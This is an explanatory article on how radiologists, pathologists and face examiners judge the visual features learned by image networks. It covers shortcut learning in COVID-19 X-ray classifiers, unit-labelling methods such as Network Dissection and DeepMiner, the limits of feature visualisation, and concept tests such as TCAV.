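# How experts check the visual features that medical-imaging and face-recognition networks learn

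## What image networks learn and what experts are asked to judge

Deep neural networks analyze mammograms, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans, and compare faces at border gates and in police investigations. Engineers train a network on a large set of images with known answers (cancer or no cancer, this person or that one), adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the answers. Nobody specifies which visual properties it should use. The patterns it learns to respond to are called its features. Some match what a doctor would look for, but others have no medical name. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of more than 200 papers, note that the features deep learning extracts automatically often cannot be interpreted in clinical terms.

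Expert review of learned features is an attempt to make the patterns a network has learned visible and have people who know the task judge them: radiologists, pathologists, dermatologists, ophthalmologists and, for faces, forensic facial examiners. Accuracy figures alone can't replace this review, because a network can reach the right answer from the wrong evidence. It will keep being right until that evidence no longer predicts the answer, for instance in a new hospital.

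### From pixels to a diagnosis

A digital X-ray is a grid of brightness values. The first layer of a convolutional network, long the standard kind of network in medical imaging, slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero. A filter with positive numbers on its left side and negative ones on its right gives a high total where bright tissue lies just to the left of dark tissue. Each filter belongs to one unit, also called a channel or neuron, and the map of its totals is that unit's activation.

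The second layer does the same to the first layer's maps, so its units can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners or textures. Dozens of layers later, a unit may respond to something as large as a rib or a printed letter. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a DenseNet-121 network on chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. By that depth, their network has reduced the whole image to a list of 1,024 numbers, called the image's embedding.

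The diagnosis takes one more step. The final layer multiplies each number z in the embedding by a learned weight w and adds the products, plus a constant b:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄ + b

The score s is the logarithm of the odds, and the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns it into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives about 88%. DeGrave's network had fifteen such outputs, one for COVID-19 and fourteen for other findings.

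A network can represent a feature in a single unit or as a direction, which is a particular combination of the embedding's numbers that rises when the pattern is present. A concept is a visual property that a person can name and recognise, such as a beard or the spiculated margin of a breast tumour (an edge with spikes radiating from it). The features a network learns do not necessarily match the concepts people use.

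### From two faces to a match

Diagnostic networks choose from a fixed list of findings, but a face-recognition network at a border gate must work on travellers who are not in its training data. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) describes the usual solution. Engineers first train a network to predict which person in a labelled database a photograph shows. To compare two new photographs, they use the network to compute an embedding of each face, called a face template, and measure how similar the two embeddings are.

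The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom divides out their lengths, so the result falls between −1 and 1. Real templates have many more entries than the three in this example. Photograph A has the template (0.8, 0.6, 0), B has (0.6, 0.8, 0) and C has (0, 0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. A and B score 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, A and C score 0.36, and B and C score 0.48. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.5, at which A and B match and the other pairs don't. At a threshold of 0.45, B and C match too. You can't tell from any of these scores whether the noses or the hairlines were similar.

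Two errors are possible. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) defines the false match rate as the proportion of different-person pairs that reach the threshold, and the false non-match rate as the proportion of same-person pairs that fall below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) drew 59,489 same-person pairs and two million different-person pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public photograph collection. For those pairs, a false match rate of 0.1% would mean 2,000 false matches, and a rate of 0.0001% would mean two. A false non-match rate of 1% would mean about 595 same-person pairs rejected.

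*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern face-recognition systems can keep false non-matches below 1% while keeping false matches below 0.0001% on the kind of images governments use, although image quality and demographics affect these rates. Even at a false match rate of one in a million, searching a database of a million strangers for one photograph yields one false match on average. False matches can have serious consequences. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented US wrongful arrests tied to face recognition.

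The errors that get through are also harder for people to catch. Edakoth and colleagues gave 801 untrained reviewers twelve pairs of faces each, nine of them false matches from one of four commercial algorithms. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest thresholds, which let through between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people. They accepted 21% of those from the strictest thresholds, which let through between one in 100,000 and one in a million. A strict threshold removes the easy mistakes and leaves pairs of people who look alike. Reviewers' error rates also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of comparable accuracy. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that some algorithms' features overlap more than others' with the ones people use. All the photographs were frontal and high-quality, so real casework is probably harder, though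 trained examiners would probably do better.

### The COVID-19 X-ray networks

In 2020, several papers reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a network to find out what it had learned, and published their study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

The positive images, 408 X-rays from 262 patients, came from figures in scientific publications and from websites. The 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources, medical or not, therefore predicted the label perfectly. Janizek, in an account from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), called this worst-case confounding, in which a network can learn to recognise the dataset without learning to recognise the disease.

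The network did very well on new images from the same two sources, but it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers tested the obvious explanations for the drop. Simpler networks generalised no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

They then made saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which are letters on an X-ray that show which side of the body is which. To test whether the letters affected the output, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's COVID-19 score rose by 13.85 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the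 odds about a millionfold, and the positive image's score fell by 5.63, which divides them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the p-values, four of these swaps raised the negative image's score more than the letter swap did, and none lowered the positive image's score more.

A feature like this is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not valid evidence for the task. The lungs also contained information about the label. When the researchers trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, it changed the opacity of the lungs as well as the letters and the image borders. Even so, they attributed only a minority of the classifier's performance to actual disease. They also warned against relying on a test at a new hospital to reveal every shortcut, because networks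 can predict a patient's sex from X-rays at any hospital, and a shortcut based on sex could still work there.

DeGrave thought clinical use of these networks was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a systematic review found a year into the pandemic. Researchers later trained classifiers to detect particular shortcuts. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, these detectors found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three datasets may still contain shortcuts that the detectors could not find.

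### Where the network looked

A saliency map shows which pixels influenced a network's output, but not which property of those pixels mattered. In one X-ray from DeGrave's paper, of a patient with COVID-19, the map highlights only the diaphragm. The same map could result if the network relied on how high the diaphragm sits in the frame, how sharply its edge stands out, or whether fluid has blunted the corner where it meets the ribs. The first depends on how the patient stood, the second partly on image processing, and the third is a medical finding. DeGrave and colleagues attribute the highlighting to positioning and the direction of the X-ray beam, since radiologists don't routinely use the diaphragm to assess COVID-19. That is a sensible inference, but it depends on knowledge of radiology that the map doesn't provide.

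Sometimes the "where" is doubtful too. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2023), in *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, applied Grad-CAM, a popular way of making saliency maps, to three networks trained for different face tasks, and it generally highlighted the centre of the face every time. On a photograph with smiling lips and crying eyes it failed to pick out the right region for either emotion. Covering parts of the image one at a time and watching the output change worked better. (Maps for a *pair* of faces bring further complications.)

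Medical images pose similar problems. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists by Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), cites a mammography study that checked whether a map's hottest point fell inside the lesion an expert had outlined. Three methods scored 0.41, 0.30 and 0.35. A low score could mean that the map misrepresents the network, or that the network really relied on something outside the lesion. A less ambiguous result in the same review comes from Adebayo and colleagues, who progressively scrambled a network's learned numbers and found that several saliency methods still produced similar heatmaps. Those maps depended largely on the edges and textures of the picture.

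### The words experts bring

Experts need a vocabulary to say what a feature is, and each profession has one. Radiologists describe mammograms with BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Under the 2013 edition, they describe a mass by its shape (oval, round or irregular), margin (circumscribed, obscured, microlobulated, indistinct or spiculated) and density. Calcifications have their own terms. The radiologist then assigns an assessment category from 0 to 6, where 5 means highly suggestive of cancer.

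Dermatologists examine moles through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that reveals structures below the skin's surface. The seven-point checklist, one scheme for scoring moles, gives two points each for an atypical pigment network (an irregular mesh of brown lines), a blue-whitish veil and atypical blood vessels. Irregular streaks, irregular pigmentation, irregular dots or globules, and signs of regression get one point each. A total of three or more raises suspicion of melanoma.

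Some engineers feed such terms into a network alongside the image. A survey by Hou and colleagues includes a breast tumour classifier with descriptors derived from BI-RADS, an eye disease classifier that counts microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels of the retina), and a pathology system that uses 607 measurements of cells and tissue.

The vocabulary for faces comes from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), whose feature list runs from hairline and eyebrows to nose, ears and chin, and includes scars and other marks. Edakoth and colleagues explain that examiners learn to set aside their overall impression of a face and compare these features one by one. Trained examiners can often identify someone from only one or two features and prefer to start with the ears, according to *The ears have it in NIST's facial recognition research* (Breeden, 2026), a report on work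 at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The medical terms have an advantage over the facial ones because their weight as evidence can be measured. Biopsies, for example, can show how often a spiculated mass is cancer. The FISWG list specifies which facial features an examiner should compare, but not how much weight to give similar earlobes.

### Naming, use and relevance

When experts approve of a feature, they may mean that its label fits what activates it (naming), that the network's output depends on it (use), or that it is valid evidence for the task (relevance).

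The letters on the COVID-19 X-rays are easy to name, and the network uses them, since swapping them changed its score, but they are not medically relevant. A feature can also be relevant but barely used. If a unit in a mammography network responded only to spiculated margins but had almost no effect on the output, radiologists would recognise and approve of the concept, but their approval would be worth very little because the diagnosis would depend on other features. Naming can also fail by itself. A radiologist might label a unit "spiculation" because its strongest activations all come from spiculated masses, when it actually responds to any bright lines that meet at a point, including surgical scars. The radiologist's judgment of spiculation would be sound, but it would not apply to the feature the unit detects.

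Aktas and colleagues similarly distinguish an explanation's plausibility, its fit with what a clinician expects, from its faithfulness, its fit with what the network computed. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, because these look exactly like good ones on the screen. Clinical experience can't reveal the difference, so someone has to intervene on the network, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters. Judging relevance does take clinical knowledge, because no experiment on the network can establish that a spiculated margin is a sign of cancer.

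It can also be unclear whether a feature is relevant. In the Allen School account, DeGrave describes a network that detects from an X-ray that the patient is elderly and raises the probability of COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. The association is real, and DeGrave calls the shortcut "not wrong per se". But a physician expects the result to rest on signs of disease in the image, and may already have taken the patient's age into account. Similarly, in face verification, a beard is useful for matching two photographs from the same afternoon but unreliable when they were taken ten years apart.

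Formal checks were rare in the first years of deep learning in radiology. A systematic review cited by Aktas and colleagues found 490 diagnostic accuracy studies between January 2016 and January 2021 that used end-to-end deep learning. Of these, 179 included an explanation of the network's output, and one used a formal measure of the explanation's quality.

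## Showing radiologists what single units detect

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers can run thousands of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Doing this by eye for every unit would take too long, since a single layer can have 2,048. Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the job for everyday photographs in *Network Dissection* (2017). A year later, a group that included radiologists adapted the method to mammograms.

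### Matching units to outlined regions

Network Dissection needs images in which people have already outlined and labelled the contents. Bau and colleagues assembled such a collection, called Broden, with labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

The method runs every image through the network and records the unit's activation map. It then finds the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images, and uses this as the unit's threshold. Maps deep in a network are coarse, so the method enlarges each one to the size of the outlines and keeps only the area above the threshold. Finally, it compares this area with the area people outlined for each concept, using a score called intersection over union:

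IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of the areas)

Both counts are totals for the whole collection. Suppose a unit's areas cover 10,000 pixels, the outlined lamps cover 8,000, and 3,000 pixels belong to both. Then 10,000 + 8,000 − 3,000 = 15,000 pixels belong to at least one, and the IoU is 3,000 / 15,000 = 0.2. The unit is named after the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

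An intersection over union (IoU) of 0.04 is a low threshold for matching a unit to a concept, because two areas of equal size pass it when they share only 8% of their pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the units showcased in Bau's paper reach an IoU of at most 0.3. In the network with the most interpretable units, only a small fraction of units passed 0.04, and about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit.

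Bau and colleagues checked their automatic labels with crowd workers, who looked at 15 highlighted images for each unit of AlexNet, an early image network. In the last convolutional layer, people agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures.

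They also tested whether single units are the right thing to examine, since a network could instead spread each concept across many units. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of those units and adjusted the next layer to undo the mixing, so the network's answers stayed the same. The number of concepts that matched a mixture was 80% lower than the number that had matched an original unit. In that network, at least, single units were a much better place to look for concepts than random mixtures.

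A bigger problem for medicine is that the method can only find what someone has outlined. Broden has no outlines of spiculated margins. Mammogram collections often include outlines of whole lesions, but not of the properties radiologists use to describe them.

### Asking the experts instead

Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, kept the first half of the method and replaced the outlines with people. They took four networks that had already trained on photographs and trained them further on the Digital Database for Screening Mammography, a public collection of 2,500 studies. They cut each mammogram into overlapping patches and labelled each patch only as cancer or not. The networks reached AUCs between 0.86 and 0.89. (The AUC is the chance that a network gives a random positive image a higher score than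 a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

For each unit, the researchers collected the patches that activated it most and highlighted the area that caused the activation. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, all co-authors, reviewed 40 to 50 units of a network in a web survey. They could open a patch to see the whole mammogram around it. They answered whether the patches showed a recognisable phenomenon, what it was, and how it related to breast cancer.

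The researchers compared BI-RADS, the vocabulary radiologists use for mammograms, with the experts' labels for 134 units from the four networks. The two overlapped considerably, even though the training labels contained no BI-RADS terms. Experts identified units for advanced cancers, large benign masses and several kinds of calcification, as well as subtler features such as spiculation, breast density and architectural distortion (tissue that looks pulled out of shape). One unit responded to the pectoral muscle, which the researchers could not place in any BI-RADS category. Some units looked spurious, with no clear connection to breast cancer, and others mixed masses with calcifications.

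It's hard to say from this how common the good units are. The researchers picked units partly because their top patches all or mostly contained cancer, which makes a medical label more likely. They didn't count how many of the 134 were clean, mixed or spurious, or report how often the three experts agreed.

### Which units a diagnosis used

In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) chose units by their influence on the output, because even a perfectly labeled unit may have little effect on the diagnosis. Their network classified patches as normal, benign or malignant, and its last convolutional layer had 2,048 units. They defined a unit's influence on a class as its maximum activation on the image multiplied by its weight for that class in the final layer.

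Suppose unit A peaks at 6 on an image and has a weight of 0.5 for the malignant class, while unit B peaks at 2 on the same image and has a weight of 0.9. A's influence is 6 × 0.5 = 3 and B's is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so A ranks first despite its smaller weight.

The influence ranking is only a rough guide to what the network computes, because the network averages each activation map before the final layer. Suppose each map has 49 positions. If unit A reaches 6 at one position and 0 everywhere else, its average is about 0.12, and it adds only 0.06 to the malignant score. If unit B is at 2 everywhere, its average is also 2, and it adds the full 1.8. A small, intense spot, such as a tiny calcification, can therefore top the ranking but hardly affect the diagnosis.

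For each of the three classes, the researchers took the 20 units that most often ranked among the eight most influential for an image. Across the test images, each class's 20 units filled 59% of the top-eight places for the normal class, 70% for the benign class and 76% for the malignant class. A radiologist and a medical physicist examined all 60 units, and at least one of them named a medical phenomenon for 45. This is a lenient standard, since it includes units for which only one expert could name a phenomenon.

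DeepMiner then used the labels to explain new diagnoses. For a mammogram with a spiculated mass, it listed the experts' labels for the most influential units and showed where each unit had activated. The labels correctly described a mass with spiculations. For a broader test, the researchers measured how similar the labels were in meaning to the words of the original radiology reports. The similarity averaged 0.627 for the most influential unit and 0.533 for the top eight. These numbers mean little, though, because any two phrases about mammograms will have related words, and the paper doesn't compare the scores with those for randomly chosen labels.

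In the most interesting example, the network classified a benign mass as malignant. The most influential unit was labeled "calcified vessels", a harmless finding, and it activated in the same place that the heatmap for the malignant class highlighted. According to Wu and colleagues, this helps explain how the network detected something benign and then misclassified it as malignant.

If the researchers are right, the label fits and the network uses the unit, but the network treats a harmless finding as evidence of cancer. There are at least two other explanations. The unit may have responded to some other property of the benign mass, such as a bright edge, so the label was wrong for this image. Or the unit may not have pushed the network towards malignancy at all. The measure of influence on the malignant class uses only the malignant weight, but the network chooses between three classes.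 A unit with a weight of 0.5 for malignant and 0.8 for benign could rank first for influence on the malignant class while making a benign answer more likely. The researchers could have tested this by setting the unit to zero and checking whether the malignant classification changed.

A later method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), keeps better accounts. It starts with the score for one answer and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. At each unit, it divides the unit's share of the score among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

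R(i ← j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here R_j is the share that has reached unit j, z_ij is what input i contributed to j (its activation times the connecting weight), and z_j is the total of those contributions. If j has a share of 6, and two inputs contributed 4 and 8 to a total of 12, they receive 2 and 4. Repeating this step down to the pixels gives an ordinary saliency map. In a chosen layer, CRP passes on only the share that belongs to one unit and sets the rest to zero. This gives a separate heatmap for that unit and the amount of the score that passed through it. *LLEXICORP* (2025), which builds on CRP to explain networks to end users, takes from it the most relevant units for a prediction and, for each unit, a relevance score, a heatmap and a set of images that best represent it.

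CRP can also choose example images in which a unit counted most towards a particular answer, rather than those that activate the unit most. The two sets can differ a lot. CRP's developers found four units in a photo classifier that all activated on buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, the units for round buttons counted towards the right answer and the unit for computer keys counted against it, even though all of them were active.

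A high relevance score doesn't mean the network needs the unit. In another example, the developers found that a classifier was using a watermark to recognise photographs of safes. They switched off the 20 units most relevant to the watermark, and the network still recognised the safe from other features. To learn whether a diagnosis depends on a unit, someone still has to remove the unit and check whether the diagnosis changes.

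### What the strongest patches leave out

An expert who labels a unit from its top patches sees only the extreme end of its behaviour. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked at the rest. One AlexNet unit seemed to be a clear monarch butterfly detector, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarch butterflies. But the collection had 1,241 monarchs, so only 5% of them reached that level, and 72 didn't activate the unit at all. When the researchers lowered the threshold to the best compromise between catching monarchs and rejecting everything else, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else. (Monarchs were rare in the collection, at 1,241 out of some 720,000 images, so even a decent detector would produce many false alarms.)

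Cancer is rare in screening. Even if all of a unit's top patches show textbook spiculated masses, the unit could miss most other such masses and respond moderately to thousands of harmless patches that no expert sees.

People also understand a unit much less well once they look past the images that activate it most. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units from nine networks on more than 1,900 crowd workers. Each worker saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images activated it more. When the new images were also extremes, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, including the larger and newer ones. The researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with new images from the 99th percentile of the unit's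 activations instead of the extremes, and accuracy dropped sharply. Nearly all the images a network processes in practice fall below that percentile.

Some units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these units polysemantic. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a unit that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. The mammogram units that mixed masses and calcifications are a medical example, although those two are related in that both matter for diagnosing cancer. If a radiologist labels such a unit "calcification" and a mass activates it in the next patient, an explanation like DeepMiner's will include a calcification that isn't there.

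Some units look mixed or get the wrong label only because the viewer can't tell which part of the image activated them. In the same study, an AI model shown five photographs of rooms described a unit as detecting "things related to indoor settings or rooms". When the researchers marked where the unit had activated, the model changed its description to "things related to lamps". This is a good reason to highlight the active region, as both mammogram studies did.

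Newer work tries to detect or separate mixed units automatically. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) describes a test in which a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, receives a unit's top 20 images with heatmaps and classifies the unit as responding to one feature or several. *DUNE* (2026) separates the concepts in a mixed unit, starting from the image regions that activate it most. This works only if all of the concepts appear in those regions. If a mammography unit responded strongly to calcifications and only moderately to skin folds, both methods might miss the skin folds. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a whole embedding as a combination of a few cleaner features, are another option.

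### Letting another network do the naming

Even 60 units is a lot of work for a radiologist. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) used Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model for mammograms, to name the units instead. They worked with two radiologists to list 763 words and phrases, 369 from mammography and the rest from everyday English. Mammo-CLIP scores how well each phrase fits each mammogram. The method then takes the 100 mammograms that activate a unit most and gives the unit the phrase that fits them best, after correcting for how well the phrase fits mammograms in general.

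Each unit gets a best phrase even when no phrase fits it well. A version of the model without any mammography training produced labels such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". With mammography training, the labels were much more medical but not always accurate. One unit's five best phrases all contained the word "calcification". A radiologist found three of the five in the unit's top images but did not find the fourth, secretory calcifications. The fifth, "stable calcification", can't be identified from a single mammogram, because it takes two examinations to know that something hasn't changed.

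Another unit seemed to detect breast implants, but one of its labels was "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms don't show. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the method sometimes matches a keyword and ignores the rest of the phrase. The evidence that the unit detects implants is weaker than it looks. Four of its top five images contained implants, but so did half of the 84 images in that test. A unit unrelated to implants would have at least four implant images in its top five about 18% of the time, and the researchers had a whole layer of units to choose from.

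Six phrases about architectural distortion matched no unit well enough to count, although the experts in 2018 had found a unit for it in a different network. The training data may have contained too few examples. But the image network that supplied the units also helped to score the phrases, so if it can't recognise architectural distortion, its scores wouldn't reliably show whether one of its units detects the distortion.

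### Synthetic images

Real images have a drawback of their own, which is that things in them occur together. If a unit's top images are all dogs, it may be responding to the whole face or only to the eyes. Activation maximisation tries to get round this by making an image from scratch. The usual starting point is random noise, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule for changing it:

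x ← x + η × ∂f(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation, and η is a small step size. The derivative is the rate at which the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.02, the derivative for that pixel is 2, and with η = 0.1 the pixel's brightness increases by 0.2. The computer updates all pixels at once and repeats this many times. On its own, this tends to produce noisy patterns that people can't interpret, so researchers add constraints that favour smoother or more natural-looking images. The results, called feature visualisations, can be striking, but they look meaningful partly because of the constraints.

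Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked ten people to pick which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit. People were right 82% of the time when guided by synthetic images, and 92% of the time when guided by ordinary photographs, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline. They were also faster and more confident with the ordinary photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. Both experiments used everyday photographs, so radiologists looking at mammograms might do better or worse.

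The dog example suggests that synthetic images should help most when people have to work out which part of a picture matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two versions of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asked crowd workers which version would activate the unit more. People got 60% right with no guide, about 67% with synthetic images, and about the same with real photographs.

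Many units don't produce a recognisable synthetic image. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers panels of 100 synthetic images per unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for fewer than 5% of the units in two of AlexNet's hidden layers. Colours and textures didn't count, so this understates how many units produce images in which people can recognise a common feature, but the concepts radiologists care about are often more complex than a texture. In a later study with 58 participants, *VITAL* (2025) produced images that people found easier to interpret than those of earlier methods, but the study compared them with other synthetic images, not with real ones.

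A clear image may also misrepresent what a unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualisations almost at will without noticeably changing how it handles real images. A hospital or regulator therefore can't rely on feature visualisations to audit a network that someone else has trained.

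Networks that nobody has tampered with have a related problem. Geirhos and colleagues studied the output units of a standard photo classifier, each of which stands for a known class. They compared how the network processes a synthetic image of a class with how it processes real photographs of that class. The network classified both the same way, but in the first two thirds of its layers, their activations were about as different as those for photographs of two unrelated classes.

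Geirhos and colleagues also proved that refining feature visualisation cannot make it fully reliable, because a function's highest and lowest points reveal very little about the rest of it. Suppose two mammography units both reach their maximum of 10 on the same spiculated mass and their minimum of 0 on the same patch of fat, but on surgical scars one gives 9 and the other gives 1. Their feature visualisations could be identical, yet the first unit would flag scars as well as masses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses about what a unit does, but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, including looking at real images.

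## Testing a network for concepts that clinicians name in advance

Network Dissection and DeepMiner start with a unit and look for a name that fits it, but clinicians often already have the names. An ophthalmologist who grades diabetic eye disease, for example, has a list of signs, such as microaneurysms, and wants to know whether the network's grades depend on them. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed a test for this, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV works on an already trained network, and the clinician defines the concept by supplying example images.

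### Finding a direction for a concept

To test a network for the concept of microaneurysms, an analyst collects one set of retinal photographs that show them and another set chosen at random. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the two sets apart. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations that is high for photographs with microaneurysms. The weights, rescaled to length 1, form the concept activation vector v, which is the direction in which the sum rises fastest.

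The analyst then works out how the network's output would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

S = ∇h · v

Here h is the network's score for one class, such as a grade of disease. The gradient ∇h lists how fast h rises as each activation in the layer increases. S is the network's sensitivity to the concept for one image.

Suppose the layer has two units and v = (0.6, 0.8). For four photographs of a given grade, the gradients are (2, −1), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (−1, 0.5). The first sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the others are 1.0, 0.3 and −0.2. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

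TCAV = (images in the class with S > 0) / (all images in the class)

In this case the TCAV score is 3/4, or 0.75. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it would still be 0.75 if every sensitivity were a thousand times smaller. If the network's last layer computes the output as a weighted sum of the embedding, the gradient is the same list of weights for every image, so the TCAV score for the embedding can only be 0 or 1.

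Any two sets of images will produce some direction, even if the concept is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. The directions for a meaningless concept are as likely to lower the output as to raise it, so its TCAV scores should average about 0.5. If a t-test finds no significant difference from 0.5, they discard the concept. The test doesn't protect against badly chosen examples. If all the microaneurysm photographs came from one clinic's camera, the direction v would partly reflect that camera's characteristics in all 500 runs, because only the random images change.

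To test TCAV on a problem with a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. In some training sets the word always matched the picture, and in others it was often random. They measured how much each network relied on the words by testing it on pictures without them, and the TCAV scores agreed closely with the results. Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the word mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

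### Grading diabetic eye disease

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) from 0, no disease, to 4, the most advanced stage. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for a sign that has no diagnostic value. The researchers discussed the results with one doctor.

The diagnostic signs in the study included scars from laser treatment. Doctors use this treatment for advanced disease, so the scars are good evidence of a high grade. But a network that relied on them would partly be detecting an earlier diagnosis, and it might miss the same disease in an untreated patient. TCAV can measure the network's sensitivity to the scars, but an ophthalmologist has to decide whether that sensitivity is acceptable.

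For grade 1, or mild disease, the score was high for microaneurysms, as it should be. It was also fairly high for aneurysms that are more typical of grade 2. The network often graded mild cases as grade 2, and Kim and colleagues saw the two findings as consistent. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. (Removing a concept's direction from a network is one way to act on such a request.)

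It isn't clear that this would help. A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that the aneurysms *raise* the grade 1 output. They would turn a mild case into a moderate one only if they raised the grade 2 output more, and the grade 1 score can't show that. The network might be bad at separating the two grades. Kim and colleagues didn't change the network to find out.

### Concepts that can be measured

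Many medical signs are a matter of degree. A pathologist doesn't ask whether a cell nucleus has a size, but how large it is. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2019), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, adapted TCAV to measurements by replacing the linear classifier with a linear regression:

c = v · a + error

Here c is the measurement for an image, such as the average area of its nuclei, and a is the layer's list of activations. The regression chooses v to make the errors small. The quality of the fit, R², is the share of the variation in c that the activations account for. The sensitivity S comes from the same formula as before, and a new score summarises it:

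Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

If R² is 0.5 and the sensitivities have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, Br is 0.25. The researchers then divide each concept's score by the largest absolute score, so the strongest concept gets 1 or −1.

The researchers' network classified small patches of lymph node tissue as tumour or normal with about 92% accuracy. They took their concepts from the Nottingham system, which pathologists use to grade breast cancer partly by how abnormal the nuclei look. They measured these concepts in 300 patches of breast tissue where people had already outlined the nuclei.

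The texture of the nuclei affected the network's output most. Higher contrast (larger differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels) pushed the network towards "tumour" (Br = 0.25, TCAV = 0.75). A texture measure called correlation, which is high when a pixel's brightness is easy to predict from its neighbour's, pushed it strongly towards "normal" (Br = −1, TCAV = 0.1). The researchers see this as agreeing with the Nottingham system, which treats unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality. The agreement is loose because a nucleus can be dark without much contrast inside it.

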